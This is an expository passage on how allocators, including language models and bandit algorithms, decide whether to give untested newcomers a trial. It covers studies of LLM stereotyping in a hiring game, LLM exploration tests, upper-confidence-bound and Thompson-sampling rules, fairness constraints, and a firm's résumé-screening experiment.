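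The third audit in the series included explicit requests for newcomers. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) sent 43 models 928,800 requests for either junior or senior professors in six disciplines. The share of recommended scholars at the requested career stage was about 33 percentage points higher for senior requests than for junior ones. Part of this gap may come from the definition of "junior", which required a first publication at most ten years old. Many junior professors published their first paper more than ten years ago, as doctoral students.

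Asking a model for a longer list can reach less famous people, but the model's knowledge runs out further down the list. When Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues asked for ten names instead of one, the share working in the right field fell by about 42 percentage points. A university searching for junior candidates would do better to give the model a list of actual applicants. This avoids the problem, but familiar names and institutions can still influence the ranking.

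### Forty hires from four invented villages

A model can settle early on a choice only if it sees the results of its choices. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted a game that psychologists had used with people. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) had proposed that people can form false stereotypes just by exploring too little.

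In the game, the model is a hiring consultant in an imaginary city whose residents come from four villages, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of 40 rounds has one job opening and one new applicant from each village. The model picks one applicant and is told whether that person suited the job. The jobs fall into four types, including well-paid professions and cleaning work. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the model is not told this.

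The researchers measured how far each village ended up in its own type of job. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a village's hires in the four types, the village's entropy is

H = −(p₁·log₂ p₁ + p₂·log₂ p₂ + p₃·log₂ p₃ + p₄·log₂ p₄),

which is 2 if its hires are evenly spread and 0 if they are all in one type. The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy of the villages. It therefore runs from 0, for no separation, to 2, for complete separation.

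Picking applicants at random gives an index of 0.25, because about ten hires per village rarely split evenly across job types. People scored 0.84, and leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39. The index would be 1.39 if every village had about 90 percent of its hires in one type of job and the rest spread evenly, and 0.84 if that share were about three quarters. Newer and larger models scored higher than their predecessors.

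The villages' names were not the cause, since models given a single vacancy with no history showed no consistent link between villages and jobs. But when the researchers replaced the villages with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used stereotyped jobs, the models separated the groups about as sharply, and in much the same way from one run to the next. Existing stereotypes seem to have set the first choices in that case, so name familiarity and early settling pushed the models' choices in the same direction.

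A greedy allocator would produce the same pattern. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior for every village in every type of job, so that each has an expected success rate of 0.5, and it happens to hire a Tufa lawyer first. It will keep hiring Tufa lawyers unless their failures at some point outnumber their successes. If their true success rate is 0.9, the probability that this ever happens is 1/9, so the Tufa keep the lawyer jobs for good with probability 8/9.

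It loses nothing by doing so, because all four villages are equally good. Even an allocator that gave proper weight to later rounds would tend to stay with a village after a success, since the success makes that village look better and gives no information about the others. The high index therefore does not prove starvation in the sense used so far. It does show unequal treatment of equals, which the fairness axiom described earlier forbids and which harms the applicants who never get a professional job.

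To see whether the models missed better candidates, Wu and colleagues changed the success rates so that each village was best at one type of job, with a rate of 0.9, and the others had rates of 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best village for a job 26.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Doubling the rounds to 80 did not help.

This test is too hard to reveal much about exploration. Its 80 rounds include about 20 openings for each type of job, or five per village if the model spreads them evenly. Picking the village with the most successes would then identify the best one only about 39 percent of the time. The models did worse than that, but no method could have done well with so little data on such similar groups.

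### What reduced the separation

Several of the remedies worked by changing the task. When Wu and colleagues lowered every success rate to 0.1, the models explored more, as the greedy account predicts, because the first hire usually fails and the allocator moves on. Asking for written reasoning helped in this version, lowering Llama 4 Maverick's index from 1.23 with direct answers to 0.31. But employers cannot make jobs harder for the sake of fairness, and with more realistic success rates, from 6 to 87 percent depending on the job, GPT-4o's index went back up to 0.82 with direct answers and 0.60 with reasoning.

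More information about the applicants also helped. In a version about settling refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education reduced the index by 0.70 on average. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo reduced it by 0.42. The researchers assigned all these features at random, so the features probably helped by giving the model something besides ethnic group to credit for a success or failure.

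Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, sometimes worked but had a much smaller effect than paying for variety. In the paid version, each hire earned an extra

1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same village for that type of job),

on top of the usual point for a success. With this bonus, almost all the models separated the villages less than random choice did, and less than people with the same incentive. Gemini was the exception.

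It worked because the bonus is larger for applicants from villages with no record. After three successful Tufa hires, an allocator with a uniform prior estimates a 0.8 probability that a fourth will succeed, and the bonus adds 0.25, for a total of 1.05. An applicant from a village with no record has an expected success rate of 0.5 and a bonus of 1, for a total of 1.5. The allocator therefore chooses the newcomer, even though it estimates that the Tufa applicant is more likely to succeed.

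But the bonus rewards variety even when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose the allocator already knows that workers from one village succeed 90 percent of the time at a type of job, and workers from the other three succeed 10 percent of the time. With ten openings, the highest total payment comes from hiring seven people from the best village and one from each of the others. The expected number of good hires is then 6.6, compared with 9 if all ten came from the best village. When Wu and colleagues ran a version in which each village suited one type of job, the bonus lowered the models' success rate too. They conclude that the hard part is knowing when to use the bonus.

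### Tests of exploration itself

The hiring game mixes exploration with social categories, while bandit problems with plain buttons test exploration alone. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose among five buttons. One button gave a reward 60 percent of the time, and each of the others did so 40 percent of the time. The prompt included the full history of presses and rewards.

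In more than 60 percent of 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best button again after an early stretch. In 5 of 10 runs with 100 rounds, it never chose the best button in the second half. A greedy algorithm failed in the same way 48 percent of the time, and Thompson sampling, the method the app store used, did so 1 percent of the time. With some other prompts, the model made the opposite mistake and kept pressing all the buttons about equally.

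The only setup that worked well combined GPT-4 with a hint about exploration, a request for written reasoning and a summary of each button's record in place of the raw history. The use of a summary in this setup suggests that the other setups failed partly because the models had trouble reading the data.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) tested exploration and exploitation separately. In the exploitation test, models received a finished history of payoffs from five buttons and had to say which button had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled, especially with long histories, while GPT-5 mini was right every time. The newer model's accuracy fits the suggestion by Wu and colleagues that better models separate groups more because they draw sharper inferences from early results.

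The models did worse when the best choice depended on the situation, as it does when the best applicant depends on the job. In a version of the test with written descriptions, a simple linear regression picked the best action about 70 percent of the time, more often than GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 has since had several successors, and an agent that can write code can run a regression itself. A code interpreter helped GPT-4 in a simpler numerical version, but it made the test much slower and more expensive.

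*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) examined how models, including some of those successors, divide a limited number of noisy measurements between trying new candidates and checking old ones before picking a winner. It splits the gap between the model's pick and the best available candidate into exploration loss, from never measuring the best candidate, and selection loss, from picking the wrong one among those measured.

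| Model | Quality of final pick | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

The three models' final picks were almost equally good, so a test of the results alone would have rated them the same. But Gemini 3.1 Pro found better candidates and lost that advantage by choosing less well among them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever chose wrongly among the few good candidates it found. All three lost more from failing to find the best candidates than from misjudging the ones they had measured. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and the prompt did not mention that the measurements were noisy, so they might do better with more reasoning and a clearer description of the task.

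*Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that the prior meaning of the options' names biases how language models explore. A candidate can get the first trial because of a familiar name, and a good result can then keep the others from getting one.

Language models did much better at suggesting what to try. Harris and Slivkins had models pick a short list of films for each of 943 users, then ran a standard bandit algorithm on the list for 1,000 rounds. Ten films chosen by the small model Mistral-7B earned about 735 points on average, compared with 570 for ten random films. It makes sense to have the model narrow a huge set of options and let an algorithm designed to explore decide how many trials each remaining option gets.

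The risk for newcomers shifts to being left off the short list. The films came from an old and widely used dataset, so the models' training data probably included text about many of them, and telling the models to ignore popularity did not significantly change the results. A film that nobody has written about might never make the list, like a new video that no retrieval program picks. An allocator that uses a model this way could fill a few places on the list at random from the candidates the model left out.

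## Counting uncertainty in a newcomer's favour

After a language model or search program draws up a short list, the allocator still has to choose who on it gets a trial. A rule that explores needs a measure of the allocator's uncertainty.

Researchers usually describe *epistemic humility* in AI as a matter of what a system tells its users. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) defines it as the capacity to make the limits of a system's reliability visible while people decide whether to rely on it, so an accurate system can lack humility if it overstates its certainty. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) sets a more active standard for language-model agents, which should identify gaps in their knowledge, use their tools to fill them, and report any remaining uncertainty. Filling the gaps is the step that matters most for newcomers, and an allocator can often do it only by giving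 them a trial.

Here, an allocator has epistemic humility if it measures its uncertainty about a candidate separately from its estimate of how good the candidate is, uses that uncertainty to help decide who gets a trial, and updates on the result.

Outsiders can test all of this with the two translators whose expected success rate is 0.5, the veteran with 100 past jobs and the newcomer with none. If the allocator's output is identical for both, it has not measured how uncertain its estimates are. If it reports more uncertainty about the newcomer but gives both the same chance of the next job, that uncertainty does not affect its choice. If a successful trial leaves the newcomer's later chances unchanged, the allocator has not learned from the trial.

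Several common practices fail one of these tests. If an empty profile gets a low score, nobody can tell from the score whether the translator is unknown or poor. A quota for translators who registered this year creates trials, but it gives the same priority to someone who has done 200 jobs since January as to someone who has done none. Random noise, such as giving one job in ten to a translator picked blindly, treats veterans and newcomers alike. *OLIVIA* (2026), which describes a learning method for language-model agents, makes the same objection to random picks.

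A lower cutoff has a similar weakness. Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, argue that organizations count the harm of trusting the wrong person but neglect the less visible harm of turning away the right one. This neglect can reinforce itself, because developers who expect most applicants to be unreliable will take a high rejection rate as a sign that the system works. Giving wrongful rejections their proper weight would lower the cutoff and help many newcomers. But it would help the veteran just as much, so it does not account for how little is known about newcomers.

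Referral to a human can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues built such a design for a widely used hiring platform in *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025). They randomly blanked out parts of each applicant's profile, recorded how the score changed, and used the spread of scores to estimate the probability that the applicant held each rank. They then compared the platform's 50 highest scorers out of 1,000 applicants with the 50 best by average rank. The two lists shared 41 names for a warehouse job, one for a sales executive and none for a business development manager. The interface puts the applicants with the most uncertain rankings in a second table for manual review, and recruiters can change how many appear there.

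The scoring model stays fixed, however, even when a recruiter finds a good applicant in the second table. The uncertainty measurement is also open to doubt, because blanking out parts of a nearly empty profile may hardly change the score. The score would then look reliable for the applicant about whom the platform has the least information. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily validate their uncertainty estimates, because nobody knows the true outcome of a screening decision. In a workshop with 30 recruiters and other specialists, one participant warned that recruiters might attribute the model's uncertainty to the applicant.

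### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

An *upper confidence bound* meets all three requirements with a simple sum. The allocator scores each candidate as

score = m + β·s,

where m is the candidate's expected success rate, s is the standard deviation of the allocator's belief about that rate, and β sets the size of the exploration bonus. The candidate with the highest score gets the job, and the outcome changes both m and s. Hedden and Raghavan call the principle "optimism in the face of uncertainty". It suits a setting in which overestimates correct themselves and underestimates may not.

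The table applies this score, with β = 1, to the translators. It also shows two other rules, posterior sampling and the Gittins index.

| Candidate | Expected rate | Upper confidence bound | Chance that posterior sampling prefers it to the incumbent | Gittins index (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, 60 of 100 | 0.598 | 0.65 | – | 0.61 |
| Veteran, 50 of 100 | 0.500 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
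| Newcomer, no record | 0.500 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Newcomer after one success | 0.600 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Newcomer after one failure | 0.400 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

The newcomer scores 0.72 and the incumbent 0.65, so the newcomer gets the next job. The veteran stays in last place. The newcomer keeps the work after a success, but a failure lowers the newcomer's score to 0.60 and the incumbent gets the following job.

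One standard deviation is therefore too small a bonus for a marketplace with many jobs ahead. With that bonus, a translator who would satisfy 80% of clients still has about a one in four chance of losing the work to the incumbent after an early run of failures. With a bonus of two standard deviations (β = 2), the newcomer scores 0.80 after a first failure and the incumbent scores 0.69, so the newcomer gets another job.

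Many versions let the bonus grow slowly with the number of rounds, so that a neglected candidate eventually gets another trial. *Ballad* (2026) instead fits the bonus to a known budget. Its algorithm chooses which of several language models to call next while a program searches for better algorithms, and the bonus is

β·√(log T / n),

where T is the total number of calls available and n is the number a model has had so far. A larger budget justifies more exploration, but only slightly more: raising T from 100 to 10,000 makes the bonus about 1.4 times as large. Because T never changes, a model's bonus shrinks with every call and never recovers. This concentrates exploration at the start, which makes sense when the end date is known. The cost is that a model with an unlucky start will return only if the others' scores fall.

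### Drawing a rate at random

*Posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, uses no explicit bonus. For each job, the allocator draws one possible success rate for each candidate from its current belief and picks the candidate with the highest draw. A candidate's chance of getting the job therefore equals the probability the allocator assigns to that candidate being best. If each faced only the incumbent, the newcomer would get the job about 36 percent of the time and the veteran about 8 percent.

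The amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the allocator is, unlike the random pick for one job in ten. It also shrinks as evidence comes in. The newcomer's 36 percent chance of being picked falls to 19 percent after one failure, 9 percent after two and just under 5 percent after three, but it never reaches zero. The app store described earlier uses this method, and its problem came from the prior.

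*OLIVIA* notes that the random draws can make decisions harder to diagnose after deployment. A translator who asked why someone else got a job would be told that the draw went the other way. Posterior sampling also ignores how many jobs remain. If the marketplace were closing after the next job, it would still choose the newcomer 36 percent of the time, losing about 0.035 successes on average, even though no later job could benefit from what it learned.

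### What a trial is worth

The *value of information* is the improvement in later decisions from knowing something now. Giving the newcomer one job lowers expected successes by 0.098. If that job revealed the newcomer's true rate, the allocator would gain about 0.05 successes in each later round, which is the newcomer's 0.36 chance of being better times the average margin of 0.15 when it is better. These gains would make up for the initial loss after two more jobs.

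Each real job reveals only one success or failure. The table shows what happens if the marketplace commits to a fixed number of trial jobs and then gives all later work to whichever translator has the higher expected rate.

| Trial jobs | Cost in expected successes | Gain per later job | Later jobs needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.001 | about 100 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.021 | about 10 |
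| 5 | 0.49 | 0.032 | about 16 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.039 | about 25 |
| 1, if it revealed the true rate | 0.098 | 0.052 | about 2 |

A single trial job has almost no value on its own, because even a success lifts the newcomer's expected rate only 0.002 above the incumbent's. An allocator that judged each trial by its immediate effect on the ranking would rarely start one. But two successes in a row would raise the newcomer's expected rate to 0.667. The first job is valuable mostly because it gives the marketplace the option to continue, which is why the marketplace needed only seven remaining jobs to justify a trial when it could stop after any failure.

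The *Gittins index* quantifies this option. Suppose the allocator can start with a candidate and switch permanently, at any time, to an alternative with a known success rate. The candidate's index is the known rate at which starting with the candidate and switching immediately are equally attractive. The allocator calculates each candidate's index from that candidate's record alone and picks the candidate with the highest. No other rule gives a higher expected total of discounted successes if the allocator chooses one candidate at a time, one candidate's results reveal nothing about another, and nothing changes for candidates while they wait.

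The discount factor γ measures how much the future matters. With γ = 0.9, as if the marketplace had a one in ten chance of closing after every job, the newcomer's index is 0.63 and the incumbent's is 0.61, so the newcomer gets a job but loses the work after one failure. With γ = 0.99, the newcomer's index starts at about 0.78 and is still about 0.67 after a failure, while the incumbent's is about 0.62, so the newcomer gets a second chance. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the bonus for the same uncertainty from 0.13 to 0.28.

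### Candidates described by features

The Gittins index becomes hard to use when one candidate's results carry information about others, as they do in hiring. *LinUCB*, a standard method for this case, gives an applicant with feature list x the score

θ̂ᵀx + α·√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

The first term is a regression prediction that uses the estimated weights θ̂. The second is the exploration bonus, in which α has the same role as β. The matrix A records which features the firm has already tried. It starts as λ times the identity matrix, and the firm adds xxᵀ for every applicant it interviews.

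If each applicant had only one feature, such as a degree subject, the bonus would simplify to α/√(λ + n), where n is the number of past interviews with people who have that feature. With λ = 1 and α = 0.25, a firm that has interviewed 500 economics majors and five theatre majors adds 0.01 to an economics major's score and 0.10 to a theatre major's. A theatre major with a predicted success rate of 0.25 would then score 0.35, ahead of an economics major with a predicted rate of 0.33, who would score 0.34. Li and colleagues used an upper-confidence-bound screener of this general kind, and it selected better people from their firm's applicants than a prediction model with group quotas did.

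The uncertainty bonus grows with any unfamiliar feature, including one that has nothing to do with the job. Suppose the features include hobbies, and an economics major is the first applicant to mention falconry. The hobby alone earns a bonus of 0.25, which raises the applicant's score from 0.34 to 0.58 and ranks them first. The firm learns from the interview that falconry probably does not matter, but the next applicant may get a bonus for another new hobby, such as beekeeping. Applicants who notice this can invent hobbies to raise their scores.

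The firm can limit this by starting from the belief that hobbies matter little. Setting λ to 100 for hobby features cuts the falconer's bonus to about 0.03. Or it can leave out features it has no reason to think relevant, but then it can't discover that one of them matters.

The number of features matters in the same way. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) ran LinUCB on texts converted into lists of numbers. With 2 to 16 numbers per text, the algorithm learned quickly but levelled off at low accuracy. With up to 768, it became more accurate but needed many more trials.

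### A chance that tracks the probability of deserving it

The methods so far give newcomers trials because the allocator benefits. Singh and colleagues reach a similar rule from fairness. They extend their axiom about pairs of candidates to whole rankings, and call a ranking rule φ-fair if, for every candidate and every position k,

P(the rule ranks the candidate in the top k) ≥ φ · P(the candidate is among the k best).

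The probability on the right comes from the allocator's beliefs, and φ runs from 0, which imposes no constraint, to 1, which is full fairness. Posterior sampling is fully fair because it draws one possible set of merits from the allocator's beliefs and ranks everyone by that draw.

For the two translators, full fairness means putting the newcomer first 36 times in 100, which loses about 0.035 successes per job. A marketplace that finds this loss too large could choose φ = 0.5, which puts the newcomer first 18 times in 100 and halves the loss. Singh and colleagues provide a method for finding the φ-fair ranking with the smallest loss when there are many candidates.

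They tested the effect on ranking quality with a standard set of film ratings, using a tenth of the ratings to form beliefs about 40 films at a time. Full fairness lowered a common quality measure by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2 percent under the most extreme settings. They note that the industry would regard a 2 percent loss as substantial. The loss was small partly because beliefs about many films overlapped, so swapping those films barely lowered quality. It would be larger where the candidates differ more clearly.

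A rule can be fair in this sense without learning anything, since a marketplace that discarded all its outcomes could still put newcomers first 36 times in 100 forever. But the constraint gives the allocator a stronger reason to learn. In the earlier job-portal example, a fair portal gets an average merit of 0.0101 per recommendation while it cannot tell which of 100 under-represented candidates is the strong one, and 1.01 once it can. Without the constraint, the portal would recommend the known majority candidate, and identifying the strong candidate would raise average merit by only 0.01.

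Fairness and exploration differ most in how they treat long shots. Suppose one candidate has a merit of exactly 1, and another has a 1 percent chance of a merit of 1,000 and otherwise a merit of 0. The long shot's expected merit is 10, so even a greedy allocator would choose it every time. A fully fair allocator would choose it one time in 100, because fairness depends on how often a candidate is better, not by how much. Singh and colleagues reply that an institution that wants long shots should define merit differently, for example as the probability of an exceptional result. That answer is consistent, but it lets the institution change who counts as deserving by redefining merit.

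### When the measure of ignorance is wrong

All these methods depend on s, the standard deviation of the allocator's belief. For a translator with a record of successes and failures, the Beta distribution gives s. A neural network normally produces a score without a measure of uncertainty, so engineers have to estimate s separately. If they estimated 0.05 for the newcomer instead of 0.22, the newcomer would score 0.55, the same as the veteran, and get no trial.

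Underestimates like this are a serious risk. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) argues that existing models struggle to capture epistemic uncertainty, largely because a single probability distribution cannot adequately express ignorance about how the data are generated. It proposes measures that represent partial knowledge explicitly. The translator example has a small version of the same problem, because Beta(2, 2) does not account for doubt about whether past newcomers are a good guide.

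Berdica and colleagues built an upper confidence bound by prompting a language model for the same prediction several times and adding the standard deviation of the answers to their average. They note that this spread reflects both the model's lack of knowledge and the randomness of its wording. If the model returned 0.5 every time for an unknown translator, the newcomer would get no bonus, however little information the model had.

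The method still did well on some tasks. In simulated film recommendations where the reward depended on what the text meant, one version had a total regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB. When the reward was a simple sum of numerical features, LinUCB did better, with a regret of 36.6 compared with 54.2 and 65.7 for the language-model versions. On a set of bank customers' messages with 77 categories, ordinary bandit algorithms matched or beat the language models at a fraction of the cost. The language models were small and dated from 2024, so newer ones might give different results.

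Another approach is to let a model choose directly and work out afterwards how much it valued uncertainty. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) did this for a language model that picked which materials to test next. For each pick, it calculated the β that would bring an upper confidence bound closest to the same choice. In the translator example, picking the newcomer over the incumbent implies a β above 0.56, and picking the incumbent implies a lower one. The model's picks beat random selection, but no constant or smoothly changing β explained them, so an outsider could not predict how much weight the model would give to the next newcomer's lack of a record.

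### Putting a bandit algorithm around a language model

Several recent designs use a language model for the reading and ordinary code for the exploration. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this helps. For 50 rounds, a language model chose which of two other models would answer arithmetic questions. One answered correctly 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, and the choosing model saw both records as they built up. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a smaller model, each tested as the chooser, all tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds and stay with it, and it was often the worse one.

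On the same task, the researchers also ran ordinary code that computed an upper confidence bound for each partner. Over 30 runs, the code mostly chose the better partner.

Choi and colleagues then used LinUCB to pick partners in larger groups of models. Its features include how much a partner's answer differs from the chooser's own and how often that partner has helped before. The bonus depends on these features as well as on the number of past contacts, so a partner can be well tested overall but untested for the current task. In groups where each model held different pieces of the evidence, LinUCB did better than random choice, while models told to balance exploration and exploitation did worse. In a group of models of differing ability, GPT-5 with the same instructions chose one much smaller model in 294 of 297 interactions.

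A language model can also supply the prior. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, tested this at NAVER WEBTOON, a South Korean online-comics company that shows readers' comments to attract people to a comic. GPT-4.1 read each new comment and predicted μ, the share of viewers who would click on it. The system rounded 40μ and 40(1 − μ) to whole numbers and started posterior sampling from

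Beta(1 + 40μ, 1 + 40(1 − μ)).

This gives the prediction the weight of 40 showings. A comment with a prediction of 0.3 starts at Beta(13, 29), and after 12 showings without a click its expected click rate is still 0.24. With the control group's uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), it would be 0.07. The real click rate was about 0.018, so both priors were far too high, and any benefit had to come from ranking the comments better.

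The test ran for four weeks in 2026, with about 595,000 users in each of two treatment groups and a control group. In the first treatment group, the priors favoured comments whose wording seemed likely to appeal to the viewer's gender. In the second, they favoured comments that conveyed what was distinctive about a comic. For comments already shown 10 to 49 times, click rates were 9.5 and 7.8 percent higher, respectively, than in the control group. The gains were not statistically significant for comments shown fewer than ten times, so the language model did not replace those first showings.

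Both priors also concentrated showings on fewer comments. The likely reason is the fixed figure of 40, which reduced the standard deviation of the belief about a new comment from 0.29 to about 0.07, so the random draws varied much less. The engineers chose that figure to make the priors' effect visible in the experiment. They used it for every comment, however well the model could predict that comment's results, so the design updates on results but does not measure how uncertain the prediction for each newcomer is.

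*Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) addresses part of this problem with an algorithm that treats the language model's predictions as extra observations. It weights them by the model's accuracy so far and reduces the weight as real data arrive. This weighting matters because a badly framed prompt led to more regret than the same algorithm had without a language model, even when the model had relevant knowledge.

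These designs need outcomes that a program can count. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes converting free-form feedback into rewards as a major obstacle. A click is easy to record, but a client's polite, slightly disappointed message about a translation is harder to classify as a success or a failure.

### Endless arrivals and slow results

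An exploration bonus applies to every newcomer. With β = 1, each new translator starts with a score of 0.72. If new ones arrive daily, an established translator with a well-known success rate of 0.70 would never get another job, although only about a fifth of newcomers are better. The Gittins index with γ = 0.9 would favour the established translator, since newcomers start at 0.63. With γ = 0.99 it would also prefer newcomers, because a marketplace that will run for a long time has more future jobs that would benefit from finding a better translator.

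An allocator can limit the successes lost to exploration with a trial budget and a stopping rule. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 jobs a month and reserves 50 of them for newcomers. If those jobs would otherwise go to the incumbent, whose success rate is 0.598, the marketplace loses about five successes a month out of 598. It might drop a newcomer when the probability that they are better than the incumbent falls below 5 percent, which happens after three failures in a row. It might also cap each trial at ten jobs so that middling newcomers do not use up the budget. If there are more newcomers than trials, it could choose among them by drawing lots, since it knows equally little about each.

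Slow outcomes create another problem, because an upper confidence bound changes only when results arrive, and the same newcomer stays in first place until then. If clients took a month to review their translations, the new translator could get every job for a month. A lender making two-year loans to an untried group with 100 applicants a year would approve about 200 of them before learning whether the first had repaid.

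One remedy is to count pending trials when calculating the standard deviation but not the expected rate. The newcomer's score would then drop below the incumbent's after seven jobs without a review, and the marketplace would wait for results before assigning the newcomer more. Posterior sampling is less affected by delayed reviews because it would give the newcomer only about a third of the jobs while they are pending.

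The other remedy is to learn from an early signal, such as whether a borrower makes the first three payments. Its value depends on how well the signal predicts the final result. In Lee and Kang's test, the priors that favoured distinctive comments lowered clicks by 5.7 percent. The share of clickers who went on to read the comic was 1.4 percent higher than in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The algorithm learned only from clicks, so it would have rated such comments lower even if they were attracting people more likely to read the comic.

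## Exploration tested on hiring data

Hiring is one of the allocation problems that are easiest to run trials in, because an interview takes a few hours of an employee's time and the firm soon decides whether it wants the applicant. Li and colleagues used one firm's records to estimate what would have happened if an algorithm with an exploration bonus had chosen whom to interview. Their study is the main direct evidence on exploration in résumé screening.

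### One firm, 88,666 applications

The firm is a Fortune 500 company that recruits for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. It received 258,527 applications from 2016 to 2019. Li and colleagues left out campus recruiting, temporary jobs, duplicates and cancelled postings, which left 88,666. Recruiters read only what applicants had submitted online and rejected about 95 percent of them. About one interview in ten led to a hire.

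The researchers used the 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017 as training data, then had two algorithms choose among the 39,947 that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019. The supervised model predicted from 106 features whether an interview would lead to a hire. The other algorithm added a bonus to the same prediction for applicants whose features were unusual in its data. Each month, each algorithm picked as many people as the recruiters had interviewed, for a total of 2,275. Both retrained as results came in, so the supervised model was a greedy allocator.

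The starting prediction was weak, with an AUC of 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5. The model learned from only roughly 470 people, because the firm hired about 9 percent of the 2,617 people it interviewed in the training period, and the researchers trained on equal numbers of hires and non-hires.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Interviews that lead to a hire |
|---|---|---|---|
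| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Model with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |
| Supervised model with a quota | about 19% | – | about 10% (estimate) |
| Exploration bonus, no data on race or gender | 14% | – | slightly under 27% (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic applicants made up 13 percent of the pool. The supervised model gave them about a third of their proportional share of interviews, and the model with the bonus gave them nearly twice their proportional share. Their bonuses were only slightly larger on average than other applicants', but when about one applicant in 18 gets an interview, a small addition can move many people across the cutoff.

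When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm with the exploration bonus, the Asian share of its interviewees rose from 43 to 63 percent. Most applicants were Asian, so being Asian lowered an applicant's bonus when the data included race. With race hidden, Asian applicants received larger bonuses because their schools and work histories were less common.

### Estimating interviews that never happened

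The demographic figures are simple counts, but the hiring rates have a selective-labels problem because the firm never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms selected. Li and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes in three ways.

The researchers first looked only at the 2,275 people the firm interviewed in the later period, and compared each algorithm's ranking with that of a model trained to imitate the recruiters. The firm hired 17.8 percent of the applicants who were in the supervised model's top quarter but not the imitation's, and 6.8 percent of those who were only in the imitation's top quarter. The results for the algorithm with the bonus were similar, at 20.3 and 6.5 percent. These are real outcomes, but the comparison doesn't count the recruiters' success in screening out hopeless applicants before the interview. It also leaves out most of the unusual applicants a bonus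 is meant to reach.

To cover everyone the algorithms chose, the researchers let each interviewee stand in for similar people whom recruiters had passed over. The estimated hiring rate is the average, over all interviewees, of

Y · a / r,

where Y is 1 if the firm hired the person and 0 if not, a is 1 if the algorithm would have picked them and 0 if not, and r is the probability that recruiters would interview someone with those features. Suppose the algorithm picks 100 theatre majors, of whom recruiters interviewed five and the firm hired one. Each interviewee has an r of 0.05 and counts as 20 people, so the estimate is 20 hires out of 100. One more hire would have doubled it to 40.

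This method produced the figures of 32 and 27 percent. Like matching rejected loan applicants with approved ones, it needs complete data and some overlap between the recruiters' choices and the algorithm's. The data are probably complete enough, because recruiters never met the applicants and the firm's software reduced each application to standard fields. To check the overlap, Li and colleagues estimated how likely recruiters were to interview each of the algorithm's picks, and found that none had a chance near zero. This check is weaker than it looks, because they trained their models on samples with equal numbers of interviewed and rejected people, which inflates such estimates. Without a correction, an applicant with a real chance of 1 in 200 would appear to have about 1 in 12.

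The last method relies on the firm having assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot quality not captured in the data, a higher share of the strict recruiters' interviews should have succeeded, but it did not. This supports the assumption behind the reweighting.

Random assignment also identifies marginal applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned to a lenient recruiter. Among these, the firm hired 8.5 percent of those with high scores from the bonus algorithm and 6.3 percent of those with low scores. For the supervised model, the figures were 8.5 and 5.6 percent. This method assumes that a lenient recruiter would interview everyone a strict one would. The researchers' models of strict and lenient recruiters' choices had a correlation of 0.69, so the two groups had similar but not identical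 preferences.

Both of those gaps are only about one standard error wide, so either could be chance. The same is true of the result that marginal applicants with high bonus scores were more often Black or Hispanic (9.8 percent, compared with 6.9 percent of low scorers). The supervised model showed a clear gap in the opposite direction, with 4.5 percent of its high scorers Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9 percent of its low scorers.

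### What the bonus costs

Li and colleagues conclude that a firm need not choose between diversity and quality. This is true in comparison with the firm's recruiters, because the exploration bonus more than doubled both the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic and the estimated hiring rate. But the bonus lowered the estimated hiring rate by five percentage points compared with the supervised model.

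The firm made about 232 hires from its 2,275 interviews in the later period. At the estimated rates, the supervised model would have needed about 725 interviews to produce that many hires, and the model with the exploration bonus about 860. Exploration would have required about 135 more interviews over 16 months, but either model would have needed over 1,400 fewer than the firm conducted.

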